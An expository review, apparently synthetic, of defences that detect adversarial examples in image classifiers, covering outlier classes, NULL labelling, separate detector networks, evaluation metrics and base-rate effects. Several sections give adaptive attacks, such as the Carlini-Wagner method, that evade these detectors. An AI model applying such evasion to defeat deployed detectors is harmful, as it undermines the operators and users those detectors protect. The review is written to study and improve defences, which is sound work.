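# Detecting adversarial examples with an extra class or a manifold test

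## What a detector of adversarial inputs does and how it is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier labels it wrongly. The standard case is a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice. One response is to build a detector, a system that can reject an input instead of labelling it. Researchers have built detectors in two main ways. Some give the classifier an extra output class for inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Others test whether an input lies off the manifold of natural images, a curved surface with few dimensions within the space of all possible pixel values. Natural images presumably lie near this surface. In both approaches the classifier is still vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the detector is meant to reject them.

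Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the problem of adversarial inputs to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by editing the messages. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" about ten years later, when they found that surprisingly small changes to an input could fool deep neural networks.

### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

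An image classifier takes in a long list of pixel intensities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one number for each of its C classes. These raw numbers are the logits, written $Z(x)$ for an input $x$. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

For example, logits of 5, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The classifier's label, $f(x)$, is the class with the highest probability.

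An adversarial example for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is a nearby image $x'$ for which $f(x') \neq y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks the wrong label in advance. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance allowed between $x$ and $x'$. Most papers on detection use either L∞ or L2 distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

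L∞ and L2 limits allow different kinds of tampering. A common L∞ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit colour value. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small colour image by that much moves it about 1.74 in L2. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white moves an image only 1.0 in L2, but also 1.0 in L∞, which is far over the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) acknowledges that neither distance matches human perception perfectly. Researchers use them because they are precise and already in common use.

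*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can matter. If a unit has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the unit's output by $\epsilon m n$. The effect grows with $n$, while the L∞ size of the change stays at $\epsilon$. In the paper's best-known demonstration, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, changed the label that the GoogLeNet network gave to a photograph.

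### The attacks and the datasets

Four attacks recur in the literature on detectors. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$, the measure of error that training drives down, with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

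Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, moving the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

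The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), keeps the number of altered pixels low. It uses gradients to find the pixels that most influence the target class, alters them, and repeats until the label changes or the number of altered pixels passes a limit.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works. For a target class $t$ it minimises

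$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where the first term is the squared L2 distance and the second falls as the target's logit overtakes its nearest rival. The constant κ sets how confident the wrong answer must be, and a search over $c$ balances the two terms. Because this attack has no fixed budget, its results usually come as a success rate together with an average distance. A defence that leaves the success rate at 100% may still have raised the distance.

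Some attacks are much stronger than others. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, advise against testing a detector on FGSM or JSMA alone, because most detectors that catch those two attacks fail against stronger ones.

The MNIST dataset has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet is much larger and has 1,000 classes. One standard network takes its images at 299 by 299 pixels. MNIST is the easiest of the three to defend, and in the 2017 study, defences that looked useful on MNIST often did little on CIFAR-10.

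### Rejecting instead of resisting

Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, divide defences by their aim. A proactive defence is meant to make the classifier itself robust, so that it labels altered images correctly. A reactive defence is meant to recognise altered images and filter them out, so that the system can discard them or send them for repair. This usage fits detectors best, but other papers classify defences differently. *Wild Patterns* (2017) uses "reactive" for measures that counter past attacks, and Serban and colleagues contrast "guards", which are placed in front of a model, with "defences by design", which alter it.

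The leading proactive method is adversarial training, which generates attacks against the classifier during training and trains it on them with the correct labels. This helps but takes more computation, and early results were limited. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks, and most other attempts did worse. According to Carlini and Wagner, researchers had turned towards detecting adversarial examples by 2017 because labelling them correctly was difficult.

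Detection is appealing because a detector only has to flag a doctored image, possibly without identifying what it shows, whereas a robust classifier has to recover the right label. A detector can also sit in front of an existing classifier that its owner would rather not retrain. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) calls detection the "seemingly easier task" but proves that, computing time aside, its advantage is at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

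A system that rejects an input also needs another way to handle it. A website can ask for another photograph. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, points out that some safety-critical applications cannot discard any input. In those applications, the system still needs a label for an input that the detector has correctly flagged.

### The detector as a function, and its error rates

Formally, a classifier maps each input to one of C labels. A detector has one more possible output, the rejection ⊥:

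$$g: \mathbb{R}^n \to \{1, \dots, C\} \cup \{\bot\}$$

With an extra class, the system rejects the input, written $g(x) = \bot$, whenever class C + 1 gets the highest probability. With a separate test, the system computes a score for how suspicious the input is, rejects it if the score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

A detector is scored by its detection rate, or true positive rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and its false positive rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs it rejects. Accuracy on a mix of adversarial and ordinary inputs is a poor substitute for these two rates. Carlini and Wagner note that a detector with 60% accuracy might be very useful if it never rejects an ordinary image, or worthless if it rejects nearly everything.

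When a detector uses a threshold, a stricter setting catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. Many papers report only the area under this curve, which, as *RAID* (2020) explains, equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores as more suspicious than a random clean one.

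That area can mislead. Imagine a detector that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 10%, and everything from there on. Its area is 0.9, which looks respectable, yet it is no use to anyone who can afford to reject only 1% of clean inputs. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask for the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate as a minimum. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) omits the area for much the same reason and fixes its threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the clean images it would have labelled correctly. (Readers comparing papers should watch the vocabulary: that one counts clean images as the positives, so its "false positives" are attacks that got through.)

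### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a 1% false positive rate may be far too high when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 1,000,000 images a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and runs a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. On average, the detector would flag 95 adversarial images and 9,999 clean ones each day.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
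|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All images | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,094 alarms, 9,999 are false, so fewer than one in a hundred is caused by an attack. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five true alarms, leaving that share below one in a hundred. Increasing it substantially requires a lower false positive rate. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 clean inputs.

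Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in computer networks in 2000, calling the problem the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that machine-learning detectors in that field had barely improved on the false alarm rates of two decades before. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still cites the problem as a reason many systems are unusable in practice.

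Papers on adversarial examples can inadvertently hide the effect. On a test set of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, the same detector would raise 960 alarms, 950 of them correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are correct, but warns that precision misleads when the test set contains a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does. The burden of a false alarm depends on what follows it. Asking a user to retake a picture is a small inconvenience, but 10,000 manual reviews a day require a lot of work.

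### Robust accuracy with detection

The rates above describe rejections, but a system's owner cares about wrong labels. For a plain classifier the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it labels correctly however the attacker perturbs them within the budget. Tramèr extends this to detectors. Stated as an accuracy, the measure is the probability, over a random test image $x$ with label $y$, that

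$$g(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad g(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x$$

An image counts as a success only if its clean version gets the correct label and every perturbed version gets either the correct label or a rejection.

The first condition, $g(x) = y$, prevents a detector from scoring well by rejecting everything. No attack can make such a detector give a wrong label, so it would score 100% if only perturbed inputs counted. But it also rejects every clean image, so $g(x) = y$ never holds and its score is 0. In general, a detector's score on this measure cannot exceed the share of clean images it both accepts and labels correctly.

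Reporting clean and robust performance separately can make a detector look better than it would on Tramèr's measure. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) sets a detector's false positive rate at 5% on CIFAR-10 and reports 88.70% accuracy on clean images and 99.27% under PGD, an attack that reduces the underlying classifier's accuracy to 0%. Accuracy under PGD can exceed clean accuracy only because the two are counted separately. On Tramèr's measure, the system could not score above 88.70%.

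This measure is arguably too lenient about rejection, because it doesn't count an error when the system rejects an image whose change is so small that it could be camera noise. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) replaces the single number with a curve over a parameter α, which runs from 0 to 1. Rejecting an image counts as an error if the perturbation is no larger than αε, where ε is the perturbation budget. At α = 0, the only rejections that count as errors are those of clean images, as in Tramèr's definition. At α = 1, every rejection within the budget is an error, and the measure becomes ordinary robust accuracy.

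No experiment can try every $x'$, so measured robust accuracy is the share of images that survived the attacks tried, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, backed by a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker's knowledge mostly determines how far a detector's measured performance falls under a better attack. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the unprotected classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and all its parameters, and tries to fool the classifier and the detector at once. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the method and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

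In the limited-knowledge case, the attacker trained a substitute detector on separate data of similar size and quality, attacked the substitute, and sent the resulting images to the real system. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer, meaning that an image that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task.

The limited-knowledge test comes last because it is useful only when a detector stops the zero-knowledge attack but fails to stop the perfect-knowledge attack. If the zero-knowledge attack succeeds, better-informed attackers can reuse it. There is also little point in testing an attacker with limited knowledge if one with perfect knowledge has already failed.

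"White-box" usually means that the attacker has full access to the model's parameters, and "black-box" that the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) consider the black-box setting closer to practice, since companies seldom publish their models' parameters. But keeping parameters secret gives little protection when adversarial examples made on a substitute model also fool the target, which is why Carlini and Wagner defended the white-box assumption in 2016 as both conservative and realistic.

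An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker usually defines a single differentiable function that is low only when the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector accepts the input, then minimises it with a strong iterative method. In the 2017 study, the obvious choice of function often made a detector look considerably more robust than it was, so an adaptive attack may fail only because the attacker chose a bad function.

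## Training a classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes. The softmax probabilities of those classes add up to 1, even for an image that shows none of them. This is true even when all the logits are low, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of −10, −20 and −20 give the first class a probability of about 0.9999.

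An extra class for adversarial inputs can take some of the probability that would otherwise go to the original classes. If three classes have logits of 5, 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.947. Adding a fourth class with a logit of 7 lowers the first class's probability to 0.118 and gives the new class 0.875, so the system rejects the input as adversarial.

Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, give another reason for an extra class, which is that natural data fills only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. As evidence, they note that classifiers usually stay reasonably accurate on data compressed to a few principal components, the directions along which it varies most. Training determines the labels near the data, but the class boundaries extend into empty space, where the labels are largely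 arbitrary. This leaves plenty of room for an attacker. Hosseini and colleagues hypothesise that a classifier could also learn where valid inputs lie and reject the rest. Adversarial examples often get high confidence, so the simpler method of rejecting low-confidence inputs would miss them.

Training examples of "the rest" are difficult to find. Even if every pixel of an MNIST image had to be either black or white, there would be about $10^{236}$ possible images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, consider it infeasible to sample all of the space outside the known classes. Both groups instead fill the extra class with adversarial examples that they make by attacking a classifier.

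### From a different distribution to a single input

Grosse and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that adversarial examples are detectable. For each class, they distinguish the real distribution of inputs from the distribution that a classifier learns from its limited training data. An adversarial version of a handwritten 7 is still a 7, so it is consistent with the real distribution. But they argue that it cannot follow the learned distribution, because the classifier would then label it correctly. Adversarial examples and training data must therefore have different distributions, and a suitable statistical test will detect the difference given enough samples.

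This argument applies to collections of inputs, so it doesn't show that anyone can recognise a single adversarial input. For example, 500 flips are enough to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time with about 99% accuracy, but a guess based on one flip is right only 55% of the time. Grosse and colleagues accept this limit. Their statistical test needed batches of 50 to 100 images to detect FGSM and JSMA attacks on an MNIST network, and it did not work reliably on single inputs.

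The argument also fails to separate adversarial examples from ordinary errors. Every classifier mislabels some ordinary test images, and by the same reasoning those images don't follow the learned distribution either, although nobody has tampered with them. A classifier can get an input wrong even if the input carries no visible sign of it. There is also no single distribution of adversarial examples, since each attack produces its own and the attacker chooses the attack.

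So the case for an extra class has to be empirical. Grosse and colleagues hypothesise that if a test can detect the shift in distribution, a classifier may be able to learn that shift, and may then recognise adversarial examples it has not seen.

### Grosse's outlier class

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the clean training data.
2. Attack this classifier to make an adversarial version $x'_i$ of each training input $x_i$.
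3. Label every $x'_i$ as class C + 1, the "outlier class", whatever the original input was and whichever attack produced it.
4. Train a new classifier, with C + 1 outputs, on the clean and adversarial inputs together.

Leaving aside how much weight each part gets, the new classifier minimises

$$\sum_i L(x_i, y_i) + L(x'_i, C+1)$$

Adversarial training would use the correct label $y_i$ in the second term too. Another difference is that Grosse and colleagues generated their adversarial examples once, against the first classifier, and did not update them as the second classifier learned. Two thirds of the inputs in each training batch were clean and one third were adversarial.

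They then attacked the new classifier directly, using test images. An attack could end with the image in the outlier class (detected), with the image in its correct class (recovered), or with a wrong label (error). On MNIST the results depended heavily on which attack had supplied the training examples:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Detected | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
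| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | FGSM, ε = 0.28 | 99.91% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| JSMA | JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 98.45% | 0.22% | 1.33% |
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 77.16% | 2.04% | 20.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 9.63% | 0% | 90.37% |

The classifier wrongly rejected only about 0.5% of clean images, and its accuracy on them fell slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

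The most worrying result is in the last row of the table, where a classifier trained to reject FGSM images caught fewer than one in ten JSMA images. It had therefore learned what FGSM does to a digit rather than what adversarial examples have in common. Training on JSMA images transferred much better to FGSM images. Grosse and colleagues suggest that JSMA images lie between the ordinary classes, whereas FGSM images lie off to one side of them. That would also explain why the classifier trained on JSMA images put many clean but hard-to-classify digits in the outlier class.

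The near-perfect results against FGSM are also less impressive than they look. An ε of 0.28 is more than a quarter of the full brightness range and about nine times the common budget of 8/255. FGSM is also designed only to raise the loss on the correct label, which it can do just as well by pushing the image into the outlier class as into a wrong class among the original ten. Grosse and colleagues' version of JSMA was a better test because it always targeted the most likely wrong class among those ten, and it still succeeded 16% of the time.

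The outlier class did worse on DREBIN, a dataset of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. Grosse and colleagues described each app by 955 yes-or-no features. FGSM fooled their network about 92% of the time, and retraining with an outlier class made almost no difference. JSMA fooled the original network nearly every time by changing an average of 2.3 features. After retraining, it succeeded just as often but had to change an average of 5.8, still less than 1% of the features. The paper's abstract reports this rise in the number of features changed as an increase of "more than 150%".

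On a third dataset, which contained blood measurements from cancer patients and controls, the result depended on the model. With an outlier class, a logistic regression still mislabelled 87.2% of the strongest FGSM inputs, while a small neural network mislabelled 0.7%. Grosse and colleagues attribute the high error to the limited capacity of logistic regression, which is too simple to separate the region containing the attacks from the rest of the input space.

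They also tested black-box attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on the same data as the defender, uses JSMA to make adversarial images against it, and then tries those images on the defended classifier. On MNIST, the defended classifier mislabelled 2.7% of these images when the substitute had no outlier class and 6.7% when it had one. They took this as evidence that the outlier class is robust to adaptive attackers. In a footnote, they concede that Carlini and Wagner have since broken the method with optimisation-based attacks, but say these attacks take more computation.

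### NULL labelling

Training with an outlier class treats every perturbed input alike, however slight the change. Hosseini and colleagues considered this a mistake, because ordinary test images also differ a little from the training images, and a classifier trained to reject every small deviation would reject many of them. They called their extra class NULL and trained the classifier to give it a higher probability for larger perturbations, measured by the number of altered pixels.

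The first step is to train the classifier briefly on clean images. The second is to decide how much probability NULL should get. For this they ran a greedy attack on validation images, changing one pixel at a time until the label changed, and recorded how many pixels each image took. The NULL probability for an input with a fraction $r$ of its pixels altered is then

$$p = f(r) = \text{share of successful attacks that altered at most a fraction } r \text{ of the pixels}$$

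For instance, if half of the successful attacks needed to change no more than 5% of the pixels, an image with 5% of its pixels changed should get a NULL probability of 0.5.

The rest of the probability goes to the real classes. Hosseini and colleagues already used label smoothing, a technique in which the correct class gets a target probability $q$ a little below 1 and the other classes share the remainder. For an adversarial input they scaled these targets down to make room for NULL:

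$$\text{correct class: } q(1-p), \qquad \text{each other class: } \frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{C-1}, \qquad \text{NULL: } p$$

On MNIST, where $q$ was 0.9, an input with $p = 0.6$ has a target of 0.36 for the correct digit, about 0.004 for each of the other nine, and 0.6 for NULL. At $p = 0.3$, the correct digit has a higher target than NULL, 0.63 compared with 0.3. The two targets are equal when $p$ is about 0.47, so the classifier learns to label lightly altered digits correctly and to reject heavily altered ones.

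The third step is the main training, which alternates between attacking the classifier and updating it. Write $v$ for the smoothed target of a clean image, $v'$ for the target with NULL in it, and $u$ for a target that gives every real class a probability of $1/C$ and NULL a probability of 0. For each image, the attack picks a random number of pixels $k$ and looks for the change $\delta^*$ that brings the output closest to $u$. The update then adjusts the classifier's parameters θ:

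$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} L(x+\delta, u) \quad \text{with } k \text{ pixels altered}$$

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \lambda L(x, v) + (1-\lambda) L(x+\delta^*, v')$$

The constant λ = 0.5 is the share of clean images in the training. This procedure is stronger than Grosse's because the attacks always target the current classifier and, since $u$ gives NULL no probability, push images away from the NULL class.

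Hosseini and colleagues tested the method only against attackers who cannot see the classifier's parameters. A "blind" attacker trains a substitute classifier on a small set of labelled images, and a black-box attacker can also query the real classifier. Against an undefended MNIST network, 66% of the blind attacker's targeted attacks transferred when the perturbation was 10% of the maximum possible, and 78% transferred at 20%. With NULL labelling, neither attacker's attacks transferred. Querying helped the black-box attacker very little, because most queries returned NULL and revealed little about the boundaries between the real classes.

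On a German dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign, the transfer rate was near zero for attacks that altered a limited number of pixels and below 10% for attacks with an L∞ limit. The classifier usually labelled lightly altered signs correctly and rejected heavily altered ones, and it made its mistakes on moderately altered signs. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, rising from 99.35% to 99.46% on MNIST and falling from 97.77% to 97.37% on traffic signs.

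These attackers were weak, however. They had only 100 labelled digits, or 150 traffic signs, to start training their substitutes, and their untargeted attacks computed the gradient only once. Although none of their adversarial examples transferred, an attacker with more data and a better attack could still produce many that do.

### Separate detectors work like an extra class

Other researchers left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, attacked a classifier, labelled the clean images 0 and the adversarial images 1, and trained a binary detector on the mixture. The detector was over 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers.

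It was also brittle. A CIFAR-10 detector trained on FGSM images with an ε of 0.03 caught 99.97% of attacks of that size and all of the larger ones, but only 0.3% of attacks with an ε of 0.01. Like Grosse's outlier class, a detector trained on FGSM did badly on JSMA. Here, a detector trained on JSMA also did badly on FGSM. Training on both attacks gave over 99% accuracy on both, but this does little to help detect a third kind of attack.

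Gong and colleagues nevertheless reported that the detector withstood a "second-round" attack. They perturbed their adversarial images again, this time to fool the detector, and it still flagged every one. It also flagged nearly every clean image perturbed in the same way. They took this as evidence of robustness, but the detector had probably learned to spot the traces of a gradient-sign step, and the second attack added another such step.

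In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to the classifier's hidden layers, so that it worked on features the classifier had already extracted. They froze the classifier, a 32-layer network for CIFAR-10, and trained only the detector. On an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, the detector was over 80% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. On ten classes of ImageNet, it was at least 85% accurate in all cases but one, in which it did no better than chance.

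Metzen and colleagues also designed an attack on both networks at once. Each step combines the gradient of the classifier's loss with that of the detector's:

$$x_{n+1} = \text{Clip}\left\{x_n + a\left[(1-\sigma)\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{cls}}) + \sigma\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{det}})\right]\right\}$$

Here $a$ is the step size, σ sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector, and Clip keeps the image within the budget. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the attack reduced the detector's accuracy almost to chance and the classifier's to below 30%, while changing each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. When the researchers trained the detector against this attack, generating new examples during training, its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ. That is a real improvement, but a detector with 70% accuracy on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images may be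 wrongly rejecting 30% of the clean ones.

A classifier with a separate detector looks different from a classifier with an extra class, but Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker can treat them as the same thing. Let $Z_F(x)$ be the classifier's logits and $Z_D(x)$ the detector's single logit, which is positive when the detector flags the input. They combine the two into one function with C + 1 outputs:

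$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \leq C \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = C+1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the classifier's logits are 5, 2 and 0. If the detector's logit is 0.4, the extra output is 1.4 × 5 = 7, which is the largest of the four, so $G$ puts the input in the extra class. If the detector's logit is −0.4, the extra output is 3, so $G$ returns the classifier's own label. Whenever the classifier's largest logit is positive, $G$ chooses the extra class if the detector's logit is positive and the classifier's label if it is negative. An image that $G$ assigns to a wrong real class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

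Other formulas for $G$ would give the same decisions, but many would be hard to attack. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, no value of the constant $c$ works well if the misclassification term varies over several orders of magnitude. Probabilities vary that much, while logits usually vary by about one order of magnitude. $G$ is nearly linear in the logits, so an attacker can replace $Z$ with $G$ in the ordinary attack.

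### The 2017 attacks

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. Three were the ones just described, and the other seven relied on principal components, statistical tests, randomisation or blurring. Seven of the ten had no public code, so they wrote their own versions. They ran their targeted L2 attack against the detectors at the three levels of attacker knowledge. Every detector failed against an attacker with perfect knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

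The three trained detectors were the least effective. Carlini and Wagner first confirmed that each could detect FGSM and JSMA almost perfectly, then retrained the detectors on examples from their own, stronger attack.

| Detector | Dataset | Detection when the attacker is unaware of it | Mean L2 distance without the detector | Mean L2 distance when the attacker targets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
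| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |

On MNIST, Grosse's and Gong's methods did well against an attacker who did not know about them. Once the attacker took them into account, the attack succeeded every time against both. The distance between the altered images and the originals rose only slightly, from 2.05 to 2.26, which is about the difference between turning four pixels from black to white and turning five. Metzen's detector raised the distance by 34%, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

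On CIFAR-10, Grosse's and Gong's methods failed even when the attacker was unaware of them. Both methods had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks. Gong and colleagues had reported near-perfect detection on the same dataset, but they had used FGSM attacks. Attackers who targeted the detectors succeeded as they had on MNIST, with less than 5% more distortion.

Hiding the model's parameters from the attacker did not help either. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half, trained one model with an outlier class on each half, and let the attacker see only the first model. The attacks transferred to the second model 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 5.3. The transfer rate between two undefended models was also 98%, at a mean distance of 5.1. Grosse and colleagues had measured error rates of only 2.7% and 6.7% in transfer tests with JSMA, even though they gave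 the attacker all of the defender's training data. Carlini and Wagner's higher success rate was probably due mainly to a stronger attack.

### Steering around the extra class

The Carlini-Wagner attack evaded the outlier class without modification. Its loss compares the target's logit with the largest of the other logits, which include the extra class's when the classifier has C + 1 outputs. Suppose the attacker wants a 3 labelled as an 8, and the logits are currently 6 for the 3, 4 for the 8 and 9 for the extra class. The extra class has the largest logit, so the next steps lower it and raise the 8's. Once the extra class's logit drops below the 3's, the attack lowers the 3's instead. It continues until the 8's logit is larger than both.

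For an attack that uses gradient descent, the extra class is one more region to avoid. To stop the attack, that region would have to cover every point within the distance budget that would otherwise be assigned to a wrong class, while excluding the clean images. The training data contains only one adversarial version of each image, made against an earlier network, so the classifier learns only where the old attack ended up. In a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions, there are many other directions to search, and the attack can find them by following the new network's gradient. Avoiding the extra class increases the attack's distance on MNIST by 10%.

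Generating new attacks throughout training, as Hosseini's and Metzen's groups did, should block more of these ways to evade detection. Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of Metzen's detector on a fixed set of attacks, so their result doesn't show how well the continually trained version would have done. But even with continual training, the extra class or detector is still a learned function with its own gradients. Carlini and Wagner remark that if adversarial examples can fool one classifier, it is no surprise that they can fool a classifier and a detector together.

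*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) still uses this design, adding an "Adversarial" label to network intrusion detectors that previously had only "Normal" and "Attack". The average success rate of attacks fell from 0.56 to 0.25, though the effect varied by attack.

In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave each real class its own "dummy" class for hard adversarial images. When an image lands in the dummy class for cats, the system labels it a cat, so it corrects the input instead of rejecting it. They had found that up to 40% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 defeat all four versions of adversarial training they tried, and concluded that it may be too strict to require a network to put clean and adversarial images in the same class. They also avoided strictly separating clean from adversarial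 images, because doing so in a trial had made the network overfit to the attack used in training.

The defended network had 58.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. But AutoAttack only tries to make some other class score higher than the correct one, and the dummy class is the easiest to reach. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduced an attack that lowers the scores of the correct class and its dummy together, giving more weight to whichever is higher. It reduced robust accuracy to 29.52%, below the 46% of Mądry's adversarially trained network, though the networks and attacks differed.

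## Filling the extra class with ordinary unfamiliar images

Grosse's outlier class learned mainly to recognise the attack that had supplied its training images. To avoid this dependence, other researchers filled the extra class with images that show none of the known classes, such as letters for a digit classifier. They hoped the classifier would learn to surround each known class with a region labelled "unknown", which would catch an attacker trying to turn a 3 into an 8. But the attacker submits only the final image, so they can easily cross a thin "unknown" region between the 3s and the 8s without being detected.

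### Noise and fooling images

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, an extra output for a "rubbish class" was already the traditional defence against inputs that a person would put in no category. To see how an ordinary classifier treats such inputs, they gave an MNIST network 10,000 images of random noise. The network assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above 0.5, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. A softmax regression made the same mistake on 59.8% of the images. They attribute these mistakes to the models' linearity, because a linear model's outputs become more extreme as the input moves away from the training data. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a learned centre, made no such mistakes, but such networks generalise poorly.

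They also trained a network that made no mistakes on the noise and was just as accurate on clean digits. It still failed when they moved the noise images a single gradient-sign step, so it had learned to reject little besides that one kind of rubbish.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for meaningless images that a network would accept. They repeatedly altered a population of images at random and kept the ones the network labelled most confidently. This produced "fooling images", which were images of static or abstract patterns that networks labelled as digits or familiar objects with over 99% confidence. To try to fix this, they added the images to the training set as class n + 1, retrained the network, and searched again.

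The remedy failed on MNIST. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the search still found unrecognisable patterns that the newest network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. The remedy worked better on ImageNet. When Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, the median confidence that new fooling images could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that their generator's regular patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator to the fooling class, which suggests that it had learned the generator's style.

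### The background class and the dustbin class

In 2018, Michael McCoyd and David Wagner, who had co-developed the 2017 attacks on detectors, proposed filling the space around the known classes with a single large, varied class of background images. They tested it on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits. McCoyd's thesis, *Background and Occlusion Defenses Against Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Patches*, reports that the background class helped detect simple attacks but not advanced ones.

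Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018) chose the images more carefully in *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*. They called their extra class the dustbin and filled it with images from two sources.

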